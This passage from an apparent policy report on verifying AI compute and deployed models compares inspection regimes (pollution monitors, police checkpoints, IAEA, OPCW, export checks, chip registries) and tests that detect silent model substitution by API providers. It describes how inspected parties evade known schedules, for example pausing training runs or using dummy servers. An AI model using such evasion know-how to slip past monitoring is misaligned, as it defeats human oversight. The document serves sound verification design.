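| Every day (six-day calendar applied as a check) | 556 | −0.1% | −2.2% to 2.0% |

Zou expected no gap at sites that sample every day, because polluters there have no unmonitored days to exploit. The estimate is close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a gap of 1.6%. The 490 six-day sites that closed during the period provide a better check. While they operated, the gap around them averaged 2.1% (standard error 0.7 points). After they closed, the gap calculated on the same six-day calendar was −0.1% (standard error 0.6 points). Pollution had risen on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on sampling days without making up for it later.

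The gap was also larger when a county was at greater risk of exceeding the annual limit for fine particles. It exceeded 7% after a month in which the county's level was above that limit, and it was close to zero when the level was far below. Factories rarely see last month's readings, but local governments do, and Zou found signs that these governments contributed to the gap. Of 6,232 public warnings that asked residents to drive less and save energy, about 100 seem to have been timed to fall on monitoring days, which made a warning about 10% more likely on those days.

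Timing theory predicts this kind of evasion when the prover knows the date in advance and the breach leaves no trace by the next visit. The theory assumes that the prover exploits every gap, but these counties seem to have exploited gaps mainly when they were close to a penalty.

No site had secret sampling dates, so the study does not show that surprise would work better. Zou sees the appeal of random sampling but doubts it is practical, because field crews and laboratories need notice and a local government that receives the dates might pass them on. Zou favours more frequent or continuous monitoring instead. The small gap at three-day sites supports this, but the agency often samples more frequently in more polluted areas, so the two groups of sites differ in other ways. Zou also found gaming at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

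### Fixed or changing locations

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police had hardly ever checked drivers for alcohol. In 2010 and 2011, the researchers randomly assigned 147 police stations to run checkpoints and kept 76 as controls. Each station first ranked its three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Officers in the fixed group always used the top road, on the day of the week they thought best, while those in the rotating group moved among all three roads on random days.

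The paper's "rotation" is therefore closer to a random redraw than to working through a list. The trial compares a known place and day with an unpredictable place and day, so it can't separate the effect of an unpredictable place from that of an unpredictable day. The table shows the change at stations that used their own officers, relative to the control stations, during the crackdown and the 90 days after it.

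| Outcome | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | −8% (−31% to +15%) | −35% (−58% to −13%) |
| Night deaths | −22% (−55% to +11%) | −36% (−75% to +4%) |

The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.49). The average station had about one night accident a month, so a 35% drop means roughly one fewer night accident every three months. The paper's abstract attributes a 17% fall in accidents and a 25% fall in deaths to rotating checkpoints, but the main text gives those figures as the average for all stations with checkpoints, whether fixed or rotating.

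The number of drunk drivers caught per night at fixed checkpoints fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign, against an overall average of 1.3, but hardly fell at rotating checkpoints. Officers who looked only at their own records from a fixed checkpoint might have concluded that drink-driving was declining, although the accident figures show no clear improvement. A verifier that finds fewer breaches over time at the clusters it always visits could also wrongly conclude that breaches are declining overall.

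However, drivers did not simply move to the next road. After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint on the second-ranked road in every area that cooperated. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there in the rotating group than in the control group. In the fixed group, where that road had never had a checkpoint, they caught 32% fewer, but this difference could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which drivers who meet police on one road suspect that the second is risky too, and try the third.

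The researchers then used the model to simulate other campaigns with 20 checkpoints each. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days, put 40% of them on the main road, and cut drink-driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign raised the reduction to 72%. This benefit fits Maschler's inspection game. If drivers already had an accurate idea of how the police operate, the best plan was a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, which cut drink-driving by 97%. These percentages are much less certain than the trial results, because the model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself.

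Surveyors in the trial went to 1,565 planned checkpoints and found police at 63% of them. Stations assigned three checkpoints a week missed more than the others. The accident figures therefore measure the effect of assigning stations a schedule that their officers only partly carried out. Calculations for AI clusters usually assume that every planned visit takes place.

### More visits or better-aimed visits

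A verifier with money for extra visits can spread them at random or let inspectors choose where to go. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied this choice with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

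The extra visits did uncover violations, and the regulator was twice as likely to cite the treated plants, according to the description of the replication data by Duflo and colleagues. The sampling formulas predict this increase but not how plants will react. The researchers suspect the visits changed little because they were poorly targeted. The deterrence condition offers another possible explanation. If a penalty is four times what a plant gains by polluting, the plant does better to comply only when its chance of detection is above 20%. Raising that chance from 5% to 10% doubles the number of plants caught but leaves polluting more profitable than complying.

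The trial increased inspections of the treated plants but didn't let the regulator choose where the additional ones went. To separate the effects of these two changes, Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the data. The model indicates that the regulator is very selective when it can choose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator caused three times as much abatement as the same number assigned at random.

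That threefold advantage comes from a model, so it depends on how well the model describes the plants' reactions. If the model is right, and abatement grows in proportion to visits, a purely random schedule would need three times as many inspections for the same reduction. This supports risk-weighted selection. Encouragingly, discretion helped even though the researchers judged the regulator's information on pollution to be poor. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

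The Gujarat regulator had some basis for guessing which plants were dirty, but a new inspectorate for AI clusters would lack this. The trial also doesn't show what happens if a prover learns which signs attract inspectors and avoids showing them.

### Conduct after a visit

The remaining question is whether inspections have any effect after the inspectors leave. For workplace safety, researchers can't answer this from ordinary records, because inspectors often visit in response to trouble. As the Daily Herald explained, studying such sites would make inspections appear to increase injuries. California's safety regulator chooses workplaces at random for some of its inspections, which avoids this problem.

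*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the regulator had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. All belonged to single-site firms in high-injury industries. The inspections took place between 1996 and 2006, and the researchers followed workers' compensation claims for up to four years afterwards. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and their cost fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

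The US Department of Labor reviewed this study and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the lists from which the regulator had drawn its random selections, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the random list, and a few skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. In the study's favour, the department noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

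This result conflicts with the simplest inspection game, in which a prover is free to violate once its only inspection is over. That game may not describe safety hazards well, because an employer who has fitted a guard to a machine has little reason to remove it when the inspector leaves, and fewer injuries mean fewer insurance claims. In terms of the model by Varas and colleagues, the quality that the inspector checks persists.

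Random visits also worked better in California than in Gujarat. Levine and colleagues compared a visit with no visit, in industries already known to be dangerous, while Duflo and colleagues compared more visits with fewer. A firm may learn from a first visit about problems it didn't know it had, but a plant that discharges untreated waste to save money learns little from a second visit.

### Applying the results to AI clusters

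All four studies concern frequent violations by large numbers of people or firms. Zou could detect a 1.6% gap because the data included 685,060 observations around the six-day sites. AI compute, by contrast, has a few large operators, and the breaches that matter most would be rare and deliberate.

With numbers that small, a trial of inspection schedules might not produce a usable result. Suppose a verifier split 400 clusters into two equal groups, doubled the visits to one, and later learned of four breaches in the ordinary group and two in the other. The extra visits may have halved the number of breaches, but if they had no effect, six breaches would still split at least that unevenly by chance more than two-thirds of the time.

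Large operators would also learn a schedule faster than drivers did. In Rajasthan, Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that news of a checkpoint spread among drivers within three days, and their model has each driver learning from personal encounters. A company with fifty clusters, or a state, would collect reports of every visit in one place, so checking the same sites on the same days would probably fail sooner against them. The local governments in Zou's study are the closest parallel among the four studies. They knew the calendar and how near they were to a penalty, and they could coordinate a response. Large pollution gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which usually run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move work by a day. An AI operator can move work at least as easily by saving a training run's progress and pausing it.

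The California findings probably apply best to accidental faults that an honest developer would want to fix once told about them, such as a filter left off after a test. They offer little evidence about a developer that deliberately hides a training run.

Penalties also differ. Drunk drivers caught in Rajasthan usually paid a fine of about $50 and lost their vehicles for as little as a day, and many went back to drinking and driving after the campaign. A company that would lose its export licence over one breach might be much easier to deter, but a state that expects only protests might be harder to deter.

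The studies of air pollution, driving and workplace safety measured harm with satellite readings, accident reports and insurance claims, none of which depended on the inspectors. Banerjee and colleagues could therefore tell that falling arrests at fixed checkpoints did not mean safer roads. A verifier of AI clusters would have no equivalent record of forbidden training. Electricity use is the nearest substitute, but a permitted training run and a forbidden one can draw the same power.

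## Inspection records: nuclear sites, chemical plants and exported goods

Inspectorates for nuclear material, chemical plants and exported goods each check part of a large number of sites or goods every year with limited staff. They have worked for decades without an independent count of the breaches they miss. Their records contain the rules they use to decide how often to return, and evidence of what happens when inspectors or officials fall behind, but can't show how an AI inspectorate would perform.

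### How nuclear inspectors set the interval

Nuclear inspectors start from two figures defined in the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The significant quantity, described earlier, is roughly enough material for one bomb. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency uses them to derive a timeliness goal, the period within which it aims to detect a diversion.

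| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides and other pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

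For metal, the monthly goal is longer than the conversion time, so it does not guarantee that inspectors will discover a diversion before the weapon parts exist. A state that removed highly enriched uranium metal the day after a monthly check could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. The conversion times are deliberately short, though, because they assume that the state has already built and tested every workshop it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly.

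The agency also distinguishes a state that takes a significant quantity all at once from one that takes small amounts until they add up to that quantity. Frequent visits help against abrupt diversion, but inspectors rely more on careful accounting over a longer period to detect slow diversion, because each missing amount may be too small to notice.

A verifier of AI compute could borrow this method, but its two quantities would not be independent, because a prover who diverts more chips finishes sooner. At full speed, 10,000 diverted H100s would take 116 days to complete the 10^26 FLOP training run discussed earlier, and 40,000 would take 29 days. Monthly visits would therefore be frequent enough for the smaller diversion and barely frequent enough for the larger one. A single interval for all clusters would make little sense unless the verifier specified the largest diversion it wanted to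 catch in time.

### From fixed intervals to targets for each state

For many states, the IAEA no longer uses a standard inspection interval for each type of facility. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method. Analysts list the routes a state could take to obtain material for a weapon, such as secretly reprocessing spent fuel from a declared reactor, and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes two to five, and long term if it takes longer.

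Shorter routes, and those involving more sensitive material, get higher detection goals. The analysts then set a target for each step on a route, which may be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. After setting these targets, they choose the inspections, including how often to carry them out and how thorough each should be. In an example from the glossary, inspectors count the fresh fuel items and check them closely enough to have a 50% chance of finding gross defects. The resulting annual plan is an internal document, and the agency can change it during the year if a visit raises questions.

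This is risk-weighted selection, with weights based on what a state could do rather than how suspicious it seems. The agency says the method lets it treat states differently without discriminating between them. By its own assessment, the results are consistent and reproducible.

By mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined method to 45 states. The expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, and a few needed a limited increase. This shows that a large inspectorate can move effort between sites without a general increase in visits, and the agency considers better randomisation one of the keys to doing so. It doesn't prove that fewer visits were enough, because the agency was working within a fixed budget.

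Random inspections already replace some scheduled visits. At some plants that make reactor fuel, the operator regularly declares its stock in an electronic mailbox and cannot alter the entries afterwards. Inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates and compare the stock with the latest entry. Because the operator files each declaration before it learns of a visit, a few inspections can test a long series of declarations. A data-centre operator could declare its chips and workloads daily in the same way, if inspectors had a way to check the workload entries.

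The glossary also lists ways a state may hide a diversion, such as borrowing material from another facility during an inspection or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment are a close parallel to the dummies. Rolling schedules are particularly vulnerable to borrowing, since inspectors who visit two sites in different months can count the same items twice. Serial numbers make it harder to double-count chips, but only if inspectors can detect altered labels.

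### What the agency does in a year

In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. For 2025, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* gives nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 locations, or about two per location. That average combines sites as different as a reprocessing plant, where inspectors may be present most of the time, and a laboratory with a few grams of uranium.

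Between visits, the agency relies on equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Inspectors checked about eight seals for every field verification. Two visits a year can be enough for a store of spent fuel because seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge between visits. Two visits a year to a cluster would provide much weaker evidence, because there is no working equivalent for monitoring what its chips compute.

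The agency has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026), but most of them are not inspectors. Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. If there were still about 280 inspectors, as in 2021, each spent an average of about 50 days in the field that year and the rest of their working time on travel, preparation, analysis and other work.

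With 50 field days, an inspector would have to check 20 chips a day to reach the 1,000 a year that Shavit assumes. That may be possible if operators bring their servers to a central place, as Shavit suggests.

The agency's yearly conclusions also depend on what states have declared. El Balad reports that the agency drew conclusions for 179 of the 190 states under safeguards in 2025. The remaining 11 have an old type of agreement for states with little nuclear material, which suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report of its material and the agency's right to verify it. The agency therefore has no baseline inventory for these states and makes no visits.

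The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 states. For another 95, it could conclude this only about declared material. To reach the broader conclusion, the agency needs wider access rights and must also search separately for undeclared activity, using satellite images, environmental samples and other information.

### A schedule interrupted by war

Iran is the clearest recent case of a missed inspection schedule. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then kept inspectors away from the damaged facilities. In a letter that July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

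By March 2026, the IAEA (2026) had lacked access to Iran's previously declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months. It called their verification "long overdue" and said it could no longer provide assurance that nobody had diverted the material. In June, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that inspectors still could not visit the damaged sites. By November, according to Sky News Arabia's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدعو إيران للتعاون حول مخزونها النووي*, the agency did not know exactly where an enrichment facility at Isfahan was or whether the facility held any nuclear material.

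By then the gap had lasted about 17 months, when the goal was one month. The missed visits don't show whether Iran diverted uranium. The schedule did let the agency name the date when verification became overdue, since both sides knew the goal beforehand. If visits had been timed purely at random with no maximum gap, Iran could have disputed for months whether any visit was late. A maximum gap for high-risk clusters would give an AI verifier the same basis for a complaint, but it would not secure access for inspectors.

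### Chemical plants

The work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is more like inspecting AI chips, because most of the plants it inspects are ordinary businesses whose products have both civilian and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts these plants into four classes. The numbers below are for a typical year just before the Covid-19 pandemic, when the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections.

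| Class | What the plants handle | How the OPCW selects them | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapon agents such as sarin, in small permitted amounts | Regular visits, according to risk | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Close precursors with limited commercial use | An initial visit, then repeat visits according to risk | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors made in bulk, such as phosgene | Weighted random selection | 19 |
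| Other chemical production facilities | Other organic chemicals, in large quantities | Weighted random selection | 169 |

For Schedule 3 plants, the convention bases the weights on spreading inspections fairly across the world and on what the OPCW knows about each plant, including its chemicals and activities. For the last class, member states may also propose which plants deserve attention. Inspectors give five days' notice for both classes. That is short enough notice to check whether a plant has equipment for making weapon agents, but it would also give the operator of a compute cluster time to stop a training run and move its files.

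The four classes receive very different coverage. Roughly 4,000 plants in the last class were open to inspection, so at 169 visits a year a full rotation would take about 24 years. The OPCW accepts this because each of these plants matters less than one that handles known weapon agents. An operator in this class can reasonably expect to go many years without a visit.

The convention also limits how many inspections one country must accept. For the two randomly selected classes together, the yearly maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared plants, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 plants can receive five inspections a year, covering up to 12.5% of its plants, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, covering up to 2%. If eight plants in each country were in breach, every plant was equally likely to be selected, and inspectors recognised every breach at the plants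 they visited, a year of inspections at the maximum would find at least one breach 69% of the time in the country with 40 plants and 15% of the time in the country with 1,000.

Such a cap protects large industries from constant disruption and helps governments agree to inspections. For AI, such a cap would give the weakest coverage to the countries with the most clusters, which are also best able to carry out a large forbidden training run. A cap based on total computing power rather than the number of sites would avoid part of this problem.

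New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, used a simpler quota. Each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year and chose the sites itself. The two sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. As in von Stengel's inspection game, the inspected side could count the visits. This mattered less with 18 visits than with one, but near the end of each year the inspected side still had an incentive to wait until the visits were used up.

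### American checks on exports to China and Hong Kong

The closest existing model for inspecting AI chips is the end-use check run by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its officers visit foreign buyers to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyers are using them as agreed. They may make the check before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have arrived, in which case it is called a post-shipment verification.

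The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examines these verifications. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong, while the United States recorded 9.35 million exports there.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications selected | Exports per verification |
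|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

These figures cover all exports, and AI chips are only a small part of them. In response to a related audit, BIS objected that most American exports fall outside its authority and that many others, such as farm goods, pose little risk to national security. The ratio therefore understates how closely BIS watches sensitive goods. It can't be converted into an inspection rate for chips, because chips are not listed separately in the published figures.

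More usefully, the auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications had remained open in the case-management system for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 had missed the deadlines for closing, which are ten days after a satisfactory result and five after any other. Half of these had been open for more than a year. The auditors write only that officers had conducted "most" of the 76, so more than 23 visits may never have taken place.

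Missing 23 of 642 visits (3.6%) would hardly affect a random schedule. If all 642 visits gave a 95% chance of detection, the remaining 619 would still give about 94%. The loss could matter more for BIS if the missed visits were to the most difficult buyers, and the audit does not establish why officers missed them. BIS still kept to its list fairly well compared with the police in the Rajasthan trial, whom surveyors found at only 63% of the planned checkpoints.

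Delays after a visit did more damage. Because staff had not closed the cases, they opened no preliminary investigation in five of the 76 cases, and in 13 they did not add the Chinese parties to an internal watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. The software could not flag overdue cases, so someone had to open each record to find them. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, for routine monitoring by supervisors and reports to senior officials. It rejected their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

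### How officials chose what to check

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examines how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) selected checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS specialists search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for transactions that seem likely to end in diversion. This is risk-weighted selection only in a loose sense, because the specialists do not choose transactions at random.

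The auditors interviewed all eight specialists responsible and found that their methods differed. One searched transactions from the previous 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. Most did not say that they used the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one was unfamiliar with them. None had prepared a risk assessment for their region. They sifted millions of records by hand and in spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. They kept no record of why they chose one shipment over another.

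The Gujarat study suggested that some flexibility is valuable, but the regulator there could compare its choices with the pollution it later measured. Without a record of the reasons for each choice, BIS can't tell which warning signs lead to violations, and new specialists can't learn from their predecessors. In 2020, the auditors had made a similar complaint about inconsistent selection. BIS responded with written guides, but these explained how to enter data and gave little help with finding suspicious shipments.

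Follow-up was also inconsistent. A check is rated "unverified" when officers can't complete it, for example because the buyer refuses to cooperate or has no premises at the stated address. Of 94 parties or cases with this rating, specialists added 26 to the watch list promptly, added 53 after a delay of at least 60 days, and left 15 off. One delay lasted 706 days. In the deterrence condition from timing theory, a breach that inspectors find but nobody acts on has the same effect as one they never find, so a check does little to deter a buyer who can keep ordering for two years after failing it.

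### What the ratings can establish

Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 544 were rated favourable, 94 unverified and 38 unfavourable, which indicates a violation. BIS cites the almost 20% that were not rated favourable as evidence that its checks work, but only 5.6% of all the checks indicated a violation. The unverified cases may include both smugglers and honest firms that had moved.

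The share of checks indicating a violation rose from 1.1% in 2022 to 7.2% in 2023. Violations may have become more common as sanctions on Russia tightened, the specialists may have become better at choosing suspects, or officers may have checked more carefully. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and they don't cover shipments that nobody checked. The auditors concluded that BIS could not really measure how much its checks improve compliance.

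This limit applies to any inspection record. An auditor can tell from the files whether inspectors made the planned visits, whether they were on time and whether anyone acted on the results, but not how many breaches the inspectors missed. A year with no findings could mean that every buyer complied, that the inspectors went to the wrong places, or that they failed to recognise what they saw.

Random checks can reduce this uncertainty. If BIS checked 300 shipments drawn at random from one category, such as AI chips, and found no violations, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of shipments in that category involved violations its officers would recognise. It could still use its remaining checks on suspicious buyers, and comparing the two groups would show whether the specialists' warning signs help find violations.

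BIS has so far declined to work out how many checks it needs. The auditors recommended that it assess the appropriate number for high-risk shipments, and BIS replied that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush their visits. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets and asked it to reconsider. Rushed visits are a real danger if managers reward the count alone, but the target need not be arbitrary. Officials can calculate it with the sampling formulas once they choose the breach rate they want to detect and the probability of detecting it.

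### A chip registry with random inspections

A registry would give BIS a current list of which chips are in which building, which its shipment records lack. Exporters would register each chip's serial number, owner and site, and owners would report every later sale or move. Inspectors could then draw chips at random and ask to see them. Checking only that exported chips have not disappeared requires a much smaller sample than the 7,600 chips a year in the example of Shavit's method, because a smuggled chip stays missing and inspectors don't have to interpret computing records.

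If smugglers had diverted 10,000 of a million registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the owner could not produce. Inspecting the sample would take at most 300 visits, one for each chip, which is about a fifth of the nearly 1,500 end-use checks BIS carries out worldwide each year.

Inspectors have to sample chips rather than companies. If ten shell companies out of 1,000 registered buyers held all the smuggled chips, inspectors who visited 30 buyers at random would have only a 26% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. When inspectors sample chips, a company's chance of selection is proportional to the number it holds, so a shell company that registers a thousand chips is much more likely to be visited than one that registers ten.

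Once inspectors are at a site, the number they should check depends on how many missing chips would matter. For a site with 10,000 registered chips and a 95% chance of detection, the NAPPO approximation gives these sample sizes:

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |

A sample of about 300 chips would therefore reveal the loss of 1% of a large site's chips. A small team could easily check that many if the inspectors only read serial numbers instead of testing each device.

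A registry would miss chips exported before it began unless their owners registered them, and owners who had already broken the rules would have the least reason to register. The first years of results would mainly cover new exports.

### Private auditors

During the period of the Russia audit, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed in ten places abroad. Agents from the United States made some further visits. Under one proposal, accredited private firms would count chips, and officials would review the reports and handle suspected violations. Large data centres already admit auditors for financial and security reviews, so the procedure would not be entirely new to them.

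An auditor who depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems. Industrial plants in Gujarat once chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. In a trial there, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

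A chip programme could copy all three features. The repeat visits would matter most, since they would also supply the figure BIS lacks. If a second team recounted a random tenth of the audited sites and found discrepancies the first team missed, the verifier could estimate how often its auditors fail to recognise a breach. The estimate would still leave out breaches disguised well enough to fool both teams.

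### Remote location checks

Instead of sampling, the verifier could check the location of every chip using the timed replies described earlier. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond between signal and reply allows for at most 150 kilometres between the server and the chip. A reply in 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly and networks add delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

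The check works well for finding a chip that has been moved to another continent, but it can't distinguish between two buildings in the same city or show what the chip is computing. Physical inspections of a small random sample would test whether anyone had extracted a chip's key and was using it to answer the check from somewhere else.

The main US proposal to require such checks by law is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and it has a companion bill in the House of Representatives. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that advanced chips have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. The bill set no rate of physical inspection, so BIS would still have to decide how many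 of the reported locations to confirm in person.

BIS would also have to decide what to do about chips that stop responding. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 4,500 of a million monitored chips would stop responding each year because they had broken, three times the number of end-use checks that BIS now makes. One visit to a large data centre could resolve many cases, and owners could return broken chips to the manufacturer as proof. Among small buyers with one or two unresponsive chips each, BIS would again have to check only a sample.

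## Measurements of deployed models between examinations

Anyone with an account can query a deployed model remotely, often for a fraction of a cent per answer, whereas inspectors have to travel to a chip. Since 2023, researchers have used this access to track models over time without the developers' help. Their measurements indicate how long a full examination stays valid and whether cheap, repeated tests can show that a new one is due.

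### Early measurements

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at daily and monthly intervals. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models were asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

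In March, GPT-4 followed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step about whether numbers were prime, in answers averaging 638 characters. In June its answers averaged four characters, and it called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "composite" would score 50%. The results therefore don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. It also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, so a March test of its refusals would have been out of date by June. However, OpenAI offered the two versions separately, so the study shows how much versions with the same product name can differ, not how often a model changes secretly.

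*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked whether online services were running the model they advertised. It tested 31 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes these models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves and compare the answers. A service is probably running something else if its answers differ from the original model's answers by more than the original's answers differ from one another.

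In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. It then flagged 11 of the 31 live endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different company's model would. The test could not determine why, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes of this kind.

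### Checking which model answers

Later studies looked at less reputable sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services 187 academic papers had used. The study tested 24 endpoints at three resellers with a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

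The researchers chose these resellers partly for their popularity, so the 46% failure rate does not apply to resellers in general, let alone to official services. They also warn that an endpoint that passes during one measurement period may not remain consistent afterwards.

A provider can make substitution harder to notice by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test designed to detect this. IRIS requests random numbers or strings from the endpoint, because each model has its own biases when generating them. A classifier scores how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model, and answers above a cut-off count as "tells".

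Suppose, with invented rates, that the advertised model produces a tell in 1% of its answers and the substitute in 50%. The auditor asks 30 questions and raises an alarm if two or more answers contain a tell.

| Requests sent to the substitute | Expected tells in 30 answers | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 4% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 28% |
| 30% | 4.7 | 96% |

In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected the diversion of 30% of requests in 85% of cases on average, and it raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough beforehand. The smaller the share of requests diverted, the more questions IRIS needs, roughly in inverse proportion. It fixes the number of questions before it contacts the suspect endpoint, so an auditor cannot keep asking until the result looks suspicious.

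Answers can differ even when a provider has not substituted another model. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model because of differences in numerical precision and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes a similar point about default instructions and sampling settings, which providers usually choose without documenting them. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup can mistake these choices for a different model. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to declare their settings, since the inventory of deployed models needs this information anyway.

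### A change test step by step

To decide whether an examination is still valid, a verifier needs to compare the model with the version that was examined. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison by sending the single letter "x" as a prompt and requesting one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests even when the model has not changed, so a single comparison is not enough.

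During the full examination, the verifier collects a reference sample of, say, ten replies to a prompt. Later it collects ten new replies to the same prompt. For each token, it averages the log probability within each sample and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic, S, is the mean of these differences.

Suppose there are only two tokens. Their average log probabilities are −0.20 and −1.80 in the reference sample, and −0.35 and −1.50 in the new one. The differences are 0.15 and 0.30, so S is 0.225.

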